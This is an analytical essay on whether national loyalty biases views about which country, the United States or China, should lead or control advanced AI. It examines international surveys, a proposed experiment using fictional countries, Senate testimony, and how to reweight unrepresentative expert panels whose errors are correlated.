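What a reader should conclude from new evidence also depends on her prior beliefs, so two readers can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a government announces that its AI system has passed an independent audit, which honest governments always pass and dishonest ones pass half the time. One reader starts out 80% sure that the government is honest, and another 40% sure. Passing is twice as likely for an honest government, so the audit should double the odds of honesty for both readers. The first should end up 89% sure and the second 57%.

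The second reader may also find more fault with the audit than the first does. This looks exactly like the selective scrutiny that Ziva Kunda described, but what that reader already knew about the government may justify the extra doubt.

In US opinion surveys, political disagreement tends to be greatest among the most sophisticated people on each side. Some experiments suggest that clever people are better at biased reasoning, but *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) points out several limitations in their designs. Knowledgeable people may also disagree more because they start with more detailed beliefs. American officials' stronger reactions to Chinese partners could come from biased reasoning or from more detailed prior beliefs.

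A different verdict can reflect bias even when beliefs explain it, because loyalty may have shaped those beliefs. The reviewer who thinks that 20% of Chinese partners have military ties may have spent ten years accepting every alarming story about China and doubting every reassuring one. In that case, loyalty produced the belief that now produces her verdict, and a study that adjusts for her beliefs would hide the bias it was meant to measure. If her figure comes from careful research, the same adjustment would be correct. Swapping the country's name therefore gives an upper limit on how much loyalty affects a judgment at that moment, but it can't show how much loyalty affected everything the person had learned before.

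Fair-minded reviewers can still check their own judgments by swapping the country's name. A reviewer with good reasons to treat Chinese partners differently should be able to state them as facts about the partners, such as work for an army laboratory, and apply them to a German who does the same. Many of the conditions that scientists set for Chinese partners pass this test, but opposing a project that meets all of them would fail it.

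### Penalising a rival without overrating oneself

Furnas and colleagues compared China, a rival, with a close ally, so their results show how much worse Americans treat China than one of the potential partners they regard most highly. Comparing China with Brazil or Indonesia might have produced a smaller gap. The study had no version with only American researchers, so it doesn't show whether Americans overrate themselves.

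Americans don't seem to overrate their own country's AI. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and asked about half of them to rate the United States in AI research compared with other industrialised countries. The others rated China. About 46% called American research above average or the best in the world, and 53% said this of Chinese research. On a scale from 0 to 3, the United States scored only 0.08 lower than China, according to the survey's *Appendix C*.

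They were probably wrong. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the survey's chapter on this subject, reports that 34% of the people presenting papers at a leading AI conference in 2017 came from American institutions and 23% from Chinese ones. Eight years later, the belief was stronger. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans were three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is, though many weren't sure. Yet 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI.

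A belief that their country is already ahead can't be why these people want it to lead. Some may fear what China would do, and others may want the jobs or the pride of coming first. People who exaggerate a rival's strength can support much the same policies as people who exaggerate their own country's, so a test that detects only boasting would miss part of the problem.

The sharing experiments mostly found that people helped their own group more than they harmed the other one. The evidence on AI points more towards suspicion of the rival, at least among Americans. This may be partly because the sharing games involved small sums, while many Americans see China as a threat to their security. Researchers studying national bias about AI should separately measure how people treat their own country and how they treat the rival.

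### Whether messages can move national feeling

Researchers can also keep the countries the same and change the argument, as Zhang and Dafoe did in the 2018 survey. Everyone read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race, and a control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the United States should invest more to stay ahead, with a leaked memo comparing China's efforts to the Manhattan Project. A third read that racing could lead both countries to use military AI they couldn't control, and that Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. A fourth read the same warning, but with Stephen Hawking's remarks on the dangers of AI and its potential for good.

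The nationalist message had no measurable effect. In the control group, 49.4% agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, compared with 47.8% of those who read the message (*Appendix B*). Americans may not respond much to such appeals, or this one may have added little because everyone, including the control group, had just read about an arms race with China.

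Musk's warning reduced support for military investment, and *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* puts the fall at 27%. This is probably a proportional fall in the average score. It can't be a fall in percentage points, because agreement fell only from 49.4% to 46.1%. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), the average was about 0.62 in the control group and 0.43 among those who read the warning, excluding people who didn't know. That drop of roughly 31% is close to the published figure. Disagreement rose by about six points, from 14% to 20%. The survey's *Executive summary* more accurately calls the decrease slight.

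The effect may also be fragile. The Musk and Hawking groups read the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents, followed by different closing quotations. Yet agreement in the Hawking group was 49.7%, about the same as in the control group. If the argument about risk had changed people's minds, it should have done so in both groups. Perhaps the mention of a world war caused the effect, or perhaps the result was partly due to chance.

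Many respondents also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Support for more military AI was almost uncorrelated with support for working with China on safety (a correlation of −0.05). This is one reason not to treat support for an American lead as hostility to China. Opinions may have changed since 2018, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation.

### The missing experiment

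The closest study to the question of who should control advanced AI is *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), which surveyed people in the United States and China about how much they trusted various bodies in the global governance of AI. Both publics trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. This symmetry suggests national bias, but respondents were rating real governments with different records. They may also have been thinking about which government would look after them, in which case both publics could be right.

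Nobody seems to have published an experiment that describes one plan for controlling advanced AI and changes only the country in charge. It wouldn't be very hard to run. A good version would recruit Americans, Chinese people and people from countries that aren't candidates for control, such as Brazil and Kenya. First, everyone would rate several countries on whether officials obey the courts, whether voters can remove their leaders, how carefully AI labs test their systems, and how the government has treated weaker states.

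A few weeks later, each person would read about a government that is about to take control of the world's most capable AI. Some would read that it is the American or the Chinese government. Others would read about a fictional country described to match the ratings they gave the United States or China, so that it has the qualities they believe the real country has but not its name. Respondents would then rate from 0 to 100 how good the arrangement would be for people everywhere and, in a separate question, for people in their own country. The separate question would let people express partiality without mixing it into their judgment about everyone else.

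The results might look like this, using invented averages for the question about people everywhere:

| Respondents | United States | Its fictional twin | China | Its fictional twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 70 | 62 | 25 | 35 |
| Chinese | 22 | 33 | 74 | 64 |
| Brazilians | 52 | 50 | 40 | 43 |

Americans in this example prefer American to Chinese control by 45 points. They prefer the American twin to the Chinese twin by 27 points, so their stated beliefs about the two countries account for that much of the gap and the names account for the other 18. Among Brazilians the names account for only 5 points, perhaps because the list of traits left out something relevant that most people know about the two countries. Subtracting those 5 points from the Americans' 18 leaves 13 that are specific to Americans, which is the best estimate of loyalty. Of these, 6 are extra support for the United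 States and 7 are extra opposition to China.

If real data showed that Brazilians prefer American control as strongly as Americans do, and for the same stated reasons, loyalty would be a poor explanation of the American view. If the countries' names accounted for most of the 45 points among Americans and almost none among Brazilians, people who believe they favour an American lead on its merits would have reason to doubt that belief. The same comparisons would apply to Chinese respondents.

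The 27 points would still need a closer look, because loyalty may have shaped the beliefs behind them. A method from research on political news could help. Respondents would estimate, for instance, how many of 100 court rulings against the Chinese government were obeyed by officials, giving a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A coin toss would then pick one of two sources, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. That source would say that the real number was higher or lower than their estimate.

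Because respondents thought both answers equally likely, they learn nothing from the answer about which source it came from, and they should still think the chance of honesty is 50%. An American who believes the source when it makes Chinese courts look worse, and doubts it when it makes them look better, can't justify this by what she already knew, because her estimate already accounts for that. The method would have to allow for people who are bad at choosing a midpoint, but asking people from both countries about both countries should make such mistakes easy to distinguish from patriotic ones.

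Respondents would easily recognize a large one-party state with strict censorship and leading AI labs as China, whatever its name, so the descriptions of fictional countries should leave out size and history, and researchers should ask respondents at the end which real country they had in mind. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, researchers would also need about 325 people for each version of a description, and about twice that to tell whether the effect differs between two nationalities.

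Getting honest answers from Chinese respondents may be the hardest part. Someone in Shanghai might hesitate to tell a survey company that the world would be better off with American AI in charge, or with any country's AI but China's. The researchers could promise anonymity, but the people who trust their government least would be the least likely to believe the promise, and their honest answers would be the most likely to differ from the official view.

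## Whether people in other countries reach the same verdict

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how much they trust the United States and China with AI. Most of these people have no national loyalty to either country, so their answers help show how much of the American preference is specific to Americans.

But outsiders have their own reasons to take sides. A Pole may want the United States to lead because American troops help protect Poland from Russia, and a Kenyan may favor China because Chinese firms built the railway she takes to work. Canadians may be swayed by the large amount of American news they read. Outsiders also tend to know less about either government than the people who live under it, and they can make the same mistakes. If the same few news agencies supply newspapers in 20 countries, agreement among those countries is weaker evidence than it looks.

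### How much of the American preference outsiders share

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the most useful survey, which the Pew Research Center ran in early 2025. Pew asked 3,605 Americans and 28,333 adults in 24 other countries how much they trusted various governments to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Across the 25 countries, a median of 55% had some or a lot of trust in their own country, 53% in the European Union, 37% in the United States and 27% in China.

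Among Americans, 44% trusted the United States and 13% trusted China, a gap of 31 percentage points. The gap between the two medians is 10 points. By this rough estimate, people elsewhere share about 10 points of the American preference, and the other 21 are specific to Americans.

But the published medians include Americans, when they should cover only outsiders. Without Americans, the medians are 36% for the United States and 29% for China, so the shared part of the gap between the two countries falls to 7 points and the American part rises to 24. Americans rate their own country 8 points higher than the median outside public does (the own-country gap) and China 16 points lower. Extra distrust of China therefore accounts for two thirds of the American part. This fits the experiments in which Americans penalised Chinese partners and Chinese chatbots but showed little sign of overrating American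 AI.

| Respondents | Trust own country | Trust the US | Trust China | US minus China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 72% | 70% | 22% | +48 |
| India | 89% | 64% | 27% | +37 |
| South Korea | 55% | 58% | 21% | +37 |
| Japan | 41% | 41% | 7% | +34 |
| **United States** | 44% | 44% | 13% | +31 |
| Poland | 53% | 37% | 13% | +24 |
| Canada | 64% | 33% | 17% | +16 |
| Australia | 65% | 30% | 15% | +15 |
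| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 43% | +13 |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 37% | 24% | +13 |
| Germany | 70% | 33% | 23% | +10 |
| Netherlands | 68% | 35% | 25% | +10 |
| Sweden | 55% | 25% | 15% | +10 |
| France | 47% | 21% | 17% | +4 |
| Brazil | 36% | 35% | 32% | +3 |
| Greece | 22% | 37% | 34% | +3 |
| Spain | 55% | 34% | 31% | +3 |
| Kenya | 54% | 62% | 61% | +1 |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | 79% | 0 |
| Italy | 37% | 32% | 33% | −1 |
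| Argentina | 33% | 35% | 39% | −4 |
| South Africa | 64% | 50% | 57% | −7 |
| Turkey | 60% | 23% | 32% | −9 |
| Indonesia | 74% | 54% | 64% | −10 |
| Mexico | 50% | 24% | 38% | −14 |

Loyalty may explain part of the 24-point difference, but Americans also hear more about Chinese hacking and espionage because they are often the targets, so the difference isn't a measure of bias. Mexicans have less reason to follow such stories. If the stories are accurate and relevant, the American verdict on China is better informed than the Mexican one.

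The 8-point gap between Americans' trust in their own country and the median outside the United States may have more to do with party than nation. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. The Democratic figure is the same as the outside median. Pew surveyed Americans in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump took office, and in most of the other countries too, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their own country. Repeating the survey under a Democratic president would help separate party loyalty from national loyalty. If Democrats then became the more trusting group by a similar margin, that would suggest that Americans' trust in their country to regulate AI depends mostly on whether their party is in power.

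In Greece, South Korea, Kenya, Nigeria and Argentina, more people trusted the United States than their own country. Nigerians were far more likely to trust either superpower (79%) than Nigeria (46%). They know their own government's failures first-hand, which may affect their trust more than loyalty does.

### Which outsiders to ask

The 7 shared points depend heavily on which countries Pew chose. Of the 24 outside publics, 16 are in NATO countries or in Australia, Japan, South Korea or Israel, all of which rely on the United States for some of their security. The United States has a median lead of between 11 and 12 points among these 16. In the other eight countries (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico), China has a median lead of 2 points, which is close to a tie. An American claiming that neutral observers agree with her would find much less support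 among these eight.

The publics that preferred the United States by a wider margin than Americans did are hardly neutral. Japan and India have territorial disputes with China, and South Korea depends on American forces to deter North Korea, which is China's ally. People in these countries may have good reasons to fear China, and they may have learned something from living near it, but those who fear a stronger China have an interest in the answer, much as Americans do.

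Grievances can push the other way. Trump was threatening both Mexico and Canada with tariffs during the survey. Mexicans leaned furthest towards China, but Canadians preferred the United States by 16 points, so the threats can't fully explain the Mexican result.

Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans trusted both countries a great deal, and only South Africans preferred one by more than a point. A defender of the American case might say that these publics don't know much about Chinese censorship, and a defender of the Chinese case might reply that they know more than most about Chinese loans and construction. Both could be right, but neither argument explains why Nigerians trust the United States more than any other foreign public does.

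Differences within countries can also be larger than differences between them. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China, compared with 21% of those aged 50 or over. People from other countries have no American or Chinese patriotism to correct for, but they may still have strong feelings about political groups in those countries, such as American conservatives.

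### What people had in mind when they answered

Regulating AI effectively is different from controlling it. Someone might expect the Chinese Communist Party to regulate AI very effectively, since it already censors the internet, but be horrified if it controlled superintelligence. Someone else might want the United States to hold the technology but doubt that Congress will pass any rules for it. The European Union's high score makes sense as a judgment about regulation, because the EU has passed a comprehensive AI law. But it is weak evidence of views about control, since Europe has no lab that matches the best American ones.

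Many respondents may not have been thinking about AI at all. In the same survey, 49% of Kenyans said they had heard or read nothing about AI, yet about 80% gave an opinion on whether the United States would regulate it well. So at least 29% of Kenyans gave an opinion despite having heard nothing about AI. In Indonesia, 43% had heard nothing about it.

These people were presumably relying on their general opinion of each country, and better-informed people seem to do the same. Poushter and colleagues report that 57% of Turks who liked the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who didn't. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%. Relying on a general opinion can be rational, because it may sum up a lot of evidence about how a government behaves. But it means we can't learn much from the survey about whether outsiders accept any particular argument, such as the one about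 courts and elections.

General opinions can also change fast. By July 2026, people in many countries viewed China more favourably than the United States, because views of China had improved and views of the United States had worsened, according to the Associated Press' *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026). Views of China also differed widely between countries. In Pew Research Center's *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (2026), 90% of Pakistanis had a favourable opinion of China, compared with 11% of Japanese people.

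Pew repeated the question about AI between February and June 2026. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The places that trusted China most were Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of them was in the 2025 survey, so the rise from 27% in 2025 to 43% isn't a trend. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, thought warmer views of China in many middle-income countries had probably contributed to the results.

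*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, describes a Pew survey of 12 countries and regions, but the medians that put China first cover only seven of them. Americans could be just as selective by quoting Pew's 2025 survey, in which most of the countries were American allies, to suggest that the world agrees with them.

If outsiders are judging the current leaders, their change of mind is reasonable, since much of the case for the United States depends on who governs it. The change is harder to explain if they are judging lasting institutions, because China's courts were no more independent in 2026 than in 2025 and the American constitution hadn't changed.

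### Who is ahead, and whom people trust

In 2026, Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI, asking separately about capability and trust. In 11 of the countries, more people put China ahead than put the United States ahead. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). Among Americans, 51% put their own country ahead and 24% put China ahead. In Germany, 23% put the United States ahead, according to flanders-china.be's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*.

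The Americans who ranked their country first were right, even though the gap between their view and everyone else's looks like national bias. American labs still have the most capable models, as Chinese officials and scholars tend to concede. People in other countries may have paid more attention to news of cheap and capable Chinese models than to the models that were still ahead. So a gap between what a country's people believe and what everyone else believes doesn't show who is mistaken, and most outsiders can be wrong about something that anyone could check.

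Americans may not have a settled view of this. In the June 2026 Pew Research Center survey mentioned earlier, more people chose China than the United States, by 36% to 12%. Pew also let people answer "about equal" (18%) or "not sure" (33%). Those options would draw some people away from both countries, so they can't explain why more people chose China in Pew's survey than in Public First's. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people or worded the question differently. Either way, the 51% is weak evidence that Americans habitually overrate their country.

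Trust went in the opposite direction from perceived capability. Public First subtracted the percentage of people who distrusted each country's models from the percentage who trusted them. Japan came first at +22, followed by the United States at +16, and China was tenth at −8.

The same subtraction on Pew's 2025 medians gives −11 for the United States and −33 for China. The gap between the two countries is similar in both surveys (24 points and 22), but people trust both countries' models much more than their regulation. Relying on a chatbot for a sound answer requires less trust in a country than relying on its government to restrain an industry, and trusting the country with advanced AI would presumably require more than either.

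Public First's results did show national favouritism. People trusted models from their own country first, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, and more than three quarters thought it important to keep their data at home. But most of those who said they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Stating a preference involves no trade-off, so it may be a poor guide to what people would accept when the alternative works less well.

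Japan's first place and the EU's lead over both superpowers in Pew's 2025 survey suggest that many people's first choice would be someone other than the United States or China. Perhaps they admire how Japan and Europe govern themselves. They may also find it easier to trust a country that seems unlikely to dominate the world.

### What Chinese respondents have said

Neither Pew in 2025 nor Public First in 2026 polled people in China, so the Americans' 44% and 13% have no Chinese counterpart. The closest comparison is the survey discussed earlier, in which Americans and Chinese people each trusted their own government most and the rival's least.

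China Brief's *Survey* (2024) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. Some of these students may one day run Chinese labs and ministries. 85% of them agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6% disagreed. The 56-point gap between that 85% and the 29% of outsiders who trust China does not measure own-country bias, because a student can think that her government should regulate AI and still doubt that it will do so well. In an American poll from 2022, 82% of adults supported regulation, although far fewer Americans trust their government to carry it out.

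The students didn't seem to think China could develop AI safely on its own. About 61% rejected the statement that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% accepted it. Surveillance and loss of privacy worried them more than any other risk of AI, including misinformation and human extinction.

It is uncertain how candid the participants were. They gave an ID from WeChat, China's main messaging app, to receive a small payment, and the authors point out that support for regulation and cooperation matches official policy. The answers about surveillance are easier to believe because they are less obviously what the government wants to hear. But the question did not name a government, so a student could have been thinking of a company or a foreign spy agency.

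### What AI researchers thought in 2019

An older survey of specialists dealt more directly with control. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. They asked each researcher to suppose that five randomly chosen organisations were each in a position to "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". The researchers then rated how much they would trust each organisation to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal).

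The averages below group researchers by where they earned their first degree, an imperfect substitute for nationality. The company figures pool seven Western firms, including Google, OpenAI and Facebook, and three Chinese ones (Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba).

| First degree from | US government | Chinese government | Western companies | Chinese companies | EU | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.08 | 0.14 | 1.16 | 0.46 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
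| China | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 2.06 | 1.85 |
| Europe | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.43 | 1.96 | 1.81 |

Researchers educated in the United States trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones by 0.71 points. Those educated in China also trusted Western companies more, but by only 0.27 points. Loyalty may help explain why the second gap is smaller, but it can't explain why researchers educated in China trusted Western companies more. They may have known the companies' records well, and some may have worked for Western companies, since very few of the survey's respondents did their research in China. Researchers who left China are unlikely to be typical of those who stayed.

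The researchers educated in Europe, who can serve as a third party, mostly agreed with those educated in the US. They trusted the US government more than the Chinese one by 0.62 points, about two thirds of the gap among the American-educated (0.94). The American-educated rated the US government 0.21 points higher than the European-educated did, a difference that could be due to chance. The Chinese-educated rated the Chinese government 1.05 points higher than the European-educated did. The Chinese-educated also gave higher ratings in general, by about 0.3 points across all the organisations, but this explains less than a third of the difference.

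On these figures, the own-country gap is much larger among the Chinese-educated. But their average for the Chinese government comes from only 14 ratings, and Europeans share alliances and political values with Americans. Researchers educated elsewhere in Asia are a better check. The survey doesn't list them separately, but its figures for Asia as a whole imply that their average rating was about 1.0 for the US government and 0.2 for the Chinese government. These researchers, who came from countries as different as India and South Korea, agreed with the Americans almost exactly. This is probably the best third-party evidence for the American view among people who understood the technology, though it rests on about 20 ratings of each government and dates from 2019.

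All three groups in the table trusted the EU and the UN more than either government. They trusted scientific associations and international research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, even more overall, with averages above 2. Patriotism can't easily explain agreement between people educated in both rival countries and in Europe. The high ratings for scientific associations could, however, reflect researchers' loyalty to their own profession. In a 2018 survey with slightly different questions, the American public gave such associations 1.35, compared with the researchers' 2.12. The public also gave the US military 1.56, one of its highest ratings, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. People in the same country can evidently disagree about who deserves trust because of their occupations.

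### Whether Americans would give up the lead

Outsiders' doubts matter more because most Americans care, to some degree, who leads in AI. In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 72% of Americans rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, called this a resounding yes to the idea that AI is a race the country must win (RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025)).

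The answers a year later look more lukewarm, partly because the options were words instead of numbers. In the June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the top two options (54% against 34%). The age gap was even larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over choosing them but only 26% of those under 30. If national loyalty drives these answers, it is much weaker, or takes a different form, among younger people.

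RAND also found that people more familiar with AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND concluded that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China and has little to do with AI. Pew found something similar abroad, where people's trust in a country to regulate AI depended on what they thought of that country.

Voters' enthusiasm for the lead also has limits. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Even on those terms, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. Most voters in the firm's March 2025 survey wanted to maintain the American lead and slow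 China's progress, so the preference for stricter rules wasn't indifference to China.

Voters can consistently want both, but their choice suggests that most don't regard second place as a catastrophe. Someone who believed that a Chinese lead would mean permanent dictatorship ought to refuse the trade, unless she thought badly regulated American AI was at least as dangerous. She might also have accepted it because she doubted that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. In the question, that loss was only a possibility, and a voter who put the chance at 5% accepted a much smaller risk than one who put it at 80%.

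## Who takes part in the discussion, and what AI models add to it

Polls reach people who rarely think about AI, but a much smaller group produces the articles, reports and testimony that influence policy. Readers often treat agreement within this group as evidence. If 200 writers independently conclude that the United States should lead in advanced AI, their agreement is strong evidence, but it may count for no more than one writer's opinion if they all read the same essays and work for the same few employers.

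### Where the participants live

Nobody has a full list of the people who write about control of AI, but two overlapping communities have discussed it for longer than most and survey their own members. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives AI risk a high priority. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and 32% elsewhere in Europe. With Canada and Australia, the total is nearly nine in ten. Only about 7% of respondents were from low- and middle-income countries, which have more than four fifths of the world's people, and about half of that 7% were from Brazil, China, India or the Philippines.

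About 12% of the respondents in the United States had come from another country, compared with 34% in the United Kingdom and 62% in Switzerland. An Indian engineer in San Francisco may feel no loyalty to America, but she reads American news and has American colleagues, so she may still mostly know what Americans know.

The most committed members are also concentrated in a few cities. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the highest engagement category, as did 51% in Washington, compared with 24% across the United States.

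The other community, LessWrong, is more American. The forum's *2014 Survey Results* put the American share at 54.7%, and in 2023 it was still 49.6%. India's share in 2023 was 2%, and China had too few respondents to appear separately. The surveys were voluntary and in English, so the figures are approximate. Chinese researchers who discuss the same risks in Chinese would mostly be missing from them.

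These figures measure who takes part in the discussion, not what they believe. When Tomás B. asked LessWrong why Chinese AGI would be worse than American AGI, he got plenty of disagreement. But a community whose members disagree can still lack people who would raise certain facts.

Governments are unevenly represented too. In 2024 the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, belonged to none of them. Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all seven, and no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The number of countries left out would probably be lower today if the count included China's new WAICO, which ten African countries have agreed to join, though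 membership doesn't guarantee influence.

### What US senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three assumptions that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and "AI nationalism", her term for the belief that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

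Witnesses used this belief to argue for light regulation. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, contrasted America's market-driven approach with China's state-driven one and warned the senators against copying Chinese rules. William Dally of Nvidia wanted to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons said China insisted that AI reinforce the Communist Party's core values, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open markets, open societies and democracy.

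Coons was right about China, whose rules for generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". His assumption that AI from American companies would strengthen democracy is weaker, since a company from any country can sell surveillance tools or flood an election with fake videos.

About two thirds of the 21 witnesses at the hearings had current or past ties to the technology industry, and nearly all worked at American institutions. The hearings are therefore weak evidence of wide agreement, though national legislatures normally hear mostly from their own citizens, and a committee in Beijing would hear even less dissent.

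The hearings also show how a claim can lose its qualifications as it gains supporters. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. He may have got the idea elsewhere, but if he got it from Altman, treating the two men as independent supporters would count Altman's opinion twice.

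Leach's evidence shows that AI nationalism was present, but not how common it was. She quotes passages that she considers representative and doesn't say how many witnesses expressed each theme or whether a second reader would have sorted the passages the same way. She is also openly critical of the industry. The witnesses didn't all think alike. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified at the hearing where Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen.

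### Reweighting a lopsided panel

One way to correct for an unrepresentative panel is to give each group the weight it would have in a fairer sample. Suppose 100 panellists vote on whether country A should lead in advanced AI. Eighty come from A, and 72 of them (90%) say yes. Of the other 20, 8 (40%) say yes. The panel supports A by 80 to 20, which looks like a consensus.

Country A, however, has only 4% of the world's population, roughly the American share. If its panellists count for 4% of the result and the others for 96%, support falls from a large majority to 42% (0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 40%).

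Real communities are less lopsided than this panel. With the same invented opinions, a group with 49.6% of its members from A, like LessWrong in 2023, would show 65% support, and one with 34.4%, like the effective altruists, would show 57%. Both groups would still show a majority for A, although the reweighted figure does not.

The 42% is also much less certain than the 80%, because 20 people now carry 96% of the weight. Each of them counts as much as 96 panellists from A. If two of them changed their votes, the result would move by almost 10 points. The reweighted panel is about as precise as a random sample of 22 people, with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way.

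Those 20 people also have to represent everyone outside A. If they are British, Canadian and German, as the outsiders in these communities often are, any weighting will use their views in place of the missing views of Indonesians and Nigerians.

Weighting responses by world population may not be right either, because Chinese citizens would get about 17% of the weight and they are no more neutral than Americans. Leaving out both countries makes more sense for a third-party judgment. In this example, that means reporting the 40% and noting that it comes from only 20 people.

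### How a hundred people can count as three

Reweighting adjusts for how many people come from each group, but not for mistakes they share. Suppose each panellist estimates how likely a government is to misuse advanced AI. Part of each person's error is their own, perhaps because they misremembered a case, and part is shared because they all read the same misleading report. Averaging the estimates cancels the individual errors but not the shared one.

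A simple formula shows how much this matters. If *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one person. With independent errors it would be 1/*n*. The group is therefore worth as much as this number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the judgments of 100 people have a correlation of 0.3, they provide as much information as the judgments of about 3.3 independent people (100/30.7). Ten thousand essays from the same circle would provide hardly more information than a hundred, because with this correlation the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3.

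Choosing people from different countries helps much more. Suppose the 100 come from ten countries, ten from each, and errors correlate at 0.3 within a country but not between countries. Each group of ten is then worth 2.7 independent judges, and the whole panel is worth 27. The gain would be smaller in practice because errors would also correlate across countries. Germans and Brazilians, for example, read some of the same American newspapers.

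The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.05, the original 100 people would be equivalent to about 17 independent judges. Nobody has measured the correlation for judgments about who should control AI, but there are reasons to doubt that it is tiny. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, 63% of respondents considered themselves at least partly members of the effective altruism community, and 38% had read all or nearly all of a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder.

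Agreement alone doesn't show that people's errors are correlated, because people also agree when they are all right. Chemists agree about the boiling point of water, but that is no reason to count them as only a few independent judges. Measuring whether errors are correlated requires questions with known answers. A researcher could take people's past forecasts about AI, such as how soon Chinese labs would match a particular American model, and check whether those who were wrong tended to be wrong in the same direction. This would give a rough idea of how independent their judgments are on questions that nobody can check yet.

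### Whether reweighting throws away knowledge

One objection to weighting answers by population is that the people who understand how a lab trains and tests its models live mostly in a few countries, above all the United States and China. If the question is whether a company's safety tests would detect a dangerous ability, weighting by population could replace informed answers with guesses.

Whether a group of experts is more accurate than a group of laypeople depends on how much the errors within each group overlap. Suppose an expert's estimate is typically off by 10 points and a layperson's by 30. If the experts' errors correlate at 0.3, the average of 100 experts will typically be off by 5.5 points, while the average of 100 laypeople with independent errors will be off by only 3. But if the laypeople's errors also correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they all saw the same film about AI, their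 average will be off by about 17 points, far more than the experts'. Laypeople probably do share many errors about technical matters, so the objection is strong for technical questions.

The case for giving technical experts more weight is weaker for other parts of the argument. An engineer in California may know a lot about training models and very little about how American governments have treated weaker countries. An Iraqi teacher or a Panamanian lawyer may know more about that. A Kenyan official has relevant experience on whether it is worse to depend on one foreign supplier or to live with two rival ones. Weighting every answer by technical expertise would lose this knowledge, and weighting by population would lose the engineer's.

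Experts outside the candidate countries can also judge technical questions. The AI researchers surveyed in 2019 had studied in many countries, and those educated in Asia outside China rated the American and Chinese governments much as those educated in the United States did. Consulting outside experts removes at least some of the effect of loyalty while keeping the expertise. It can't remove every source of bias, because experts everywhere read the same journals and often want to work for the same companies.

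### Which countries AI models favour

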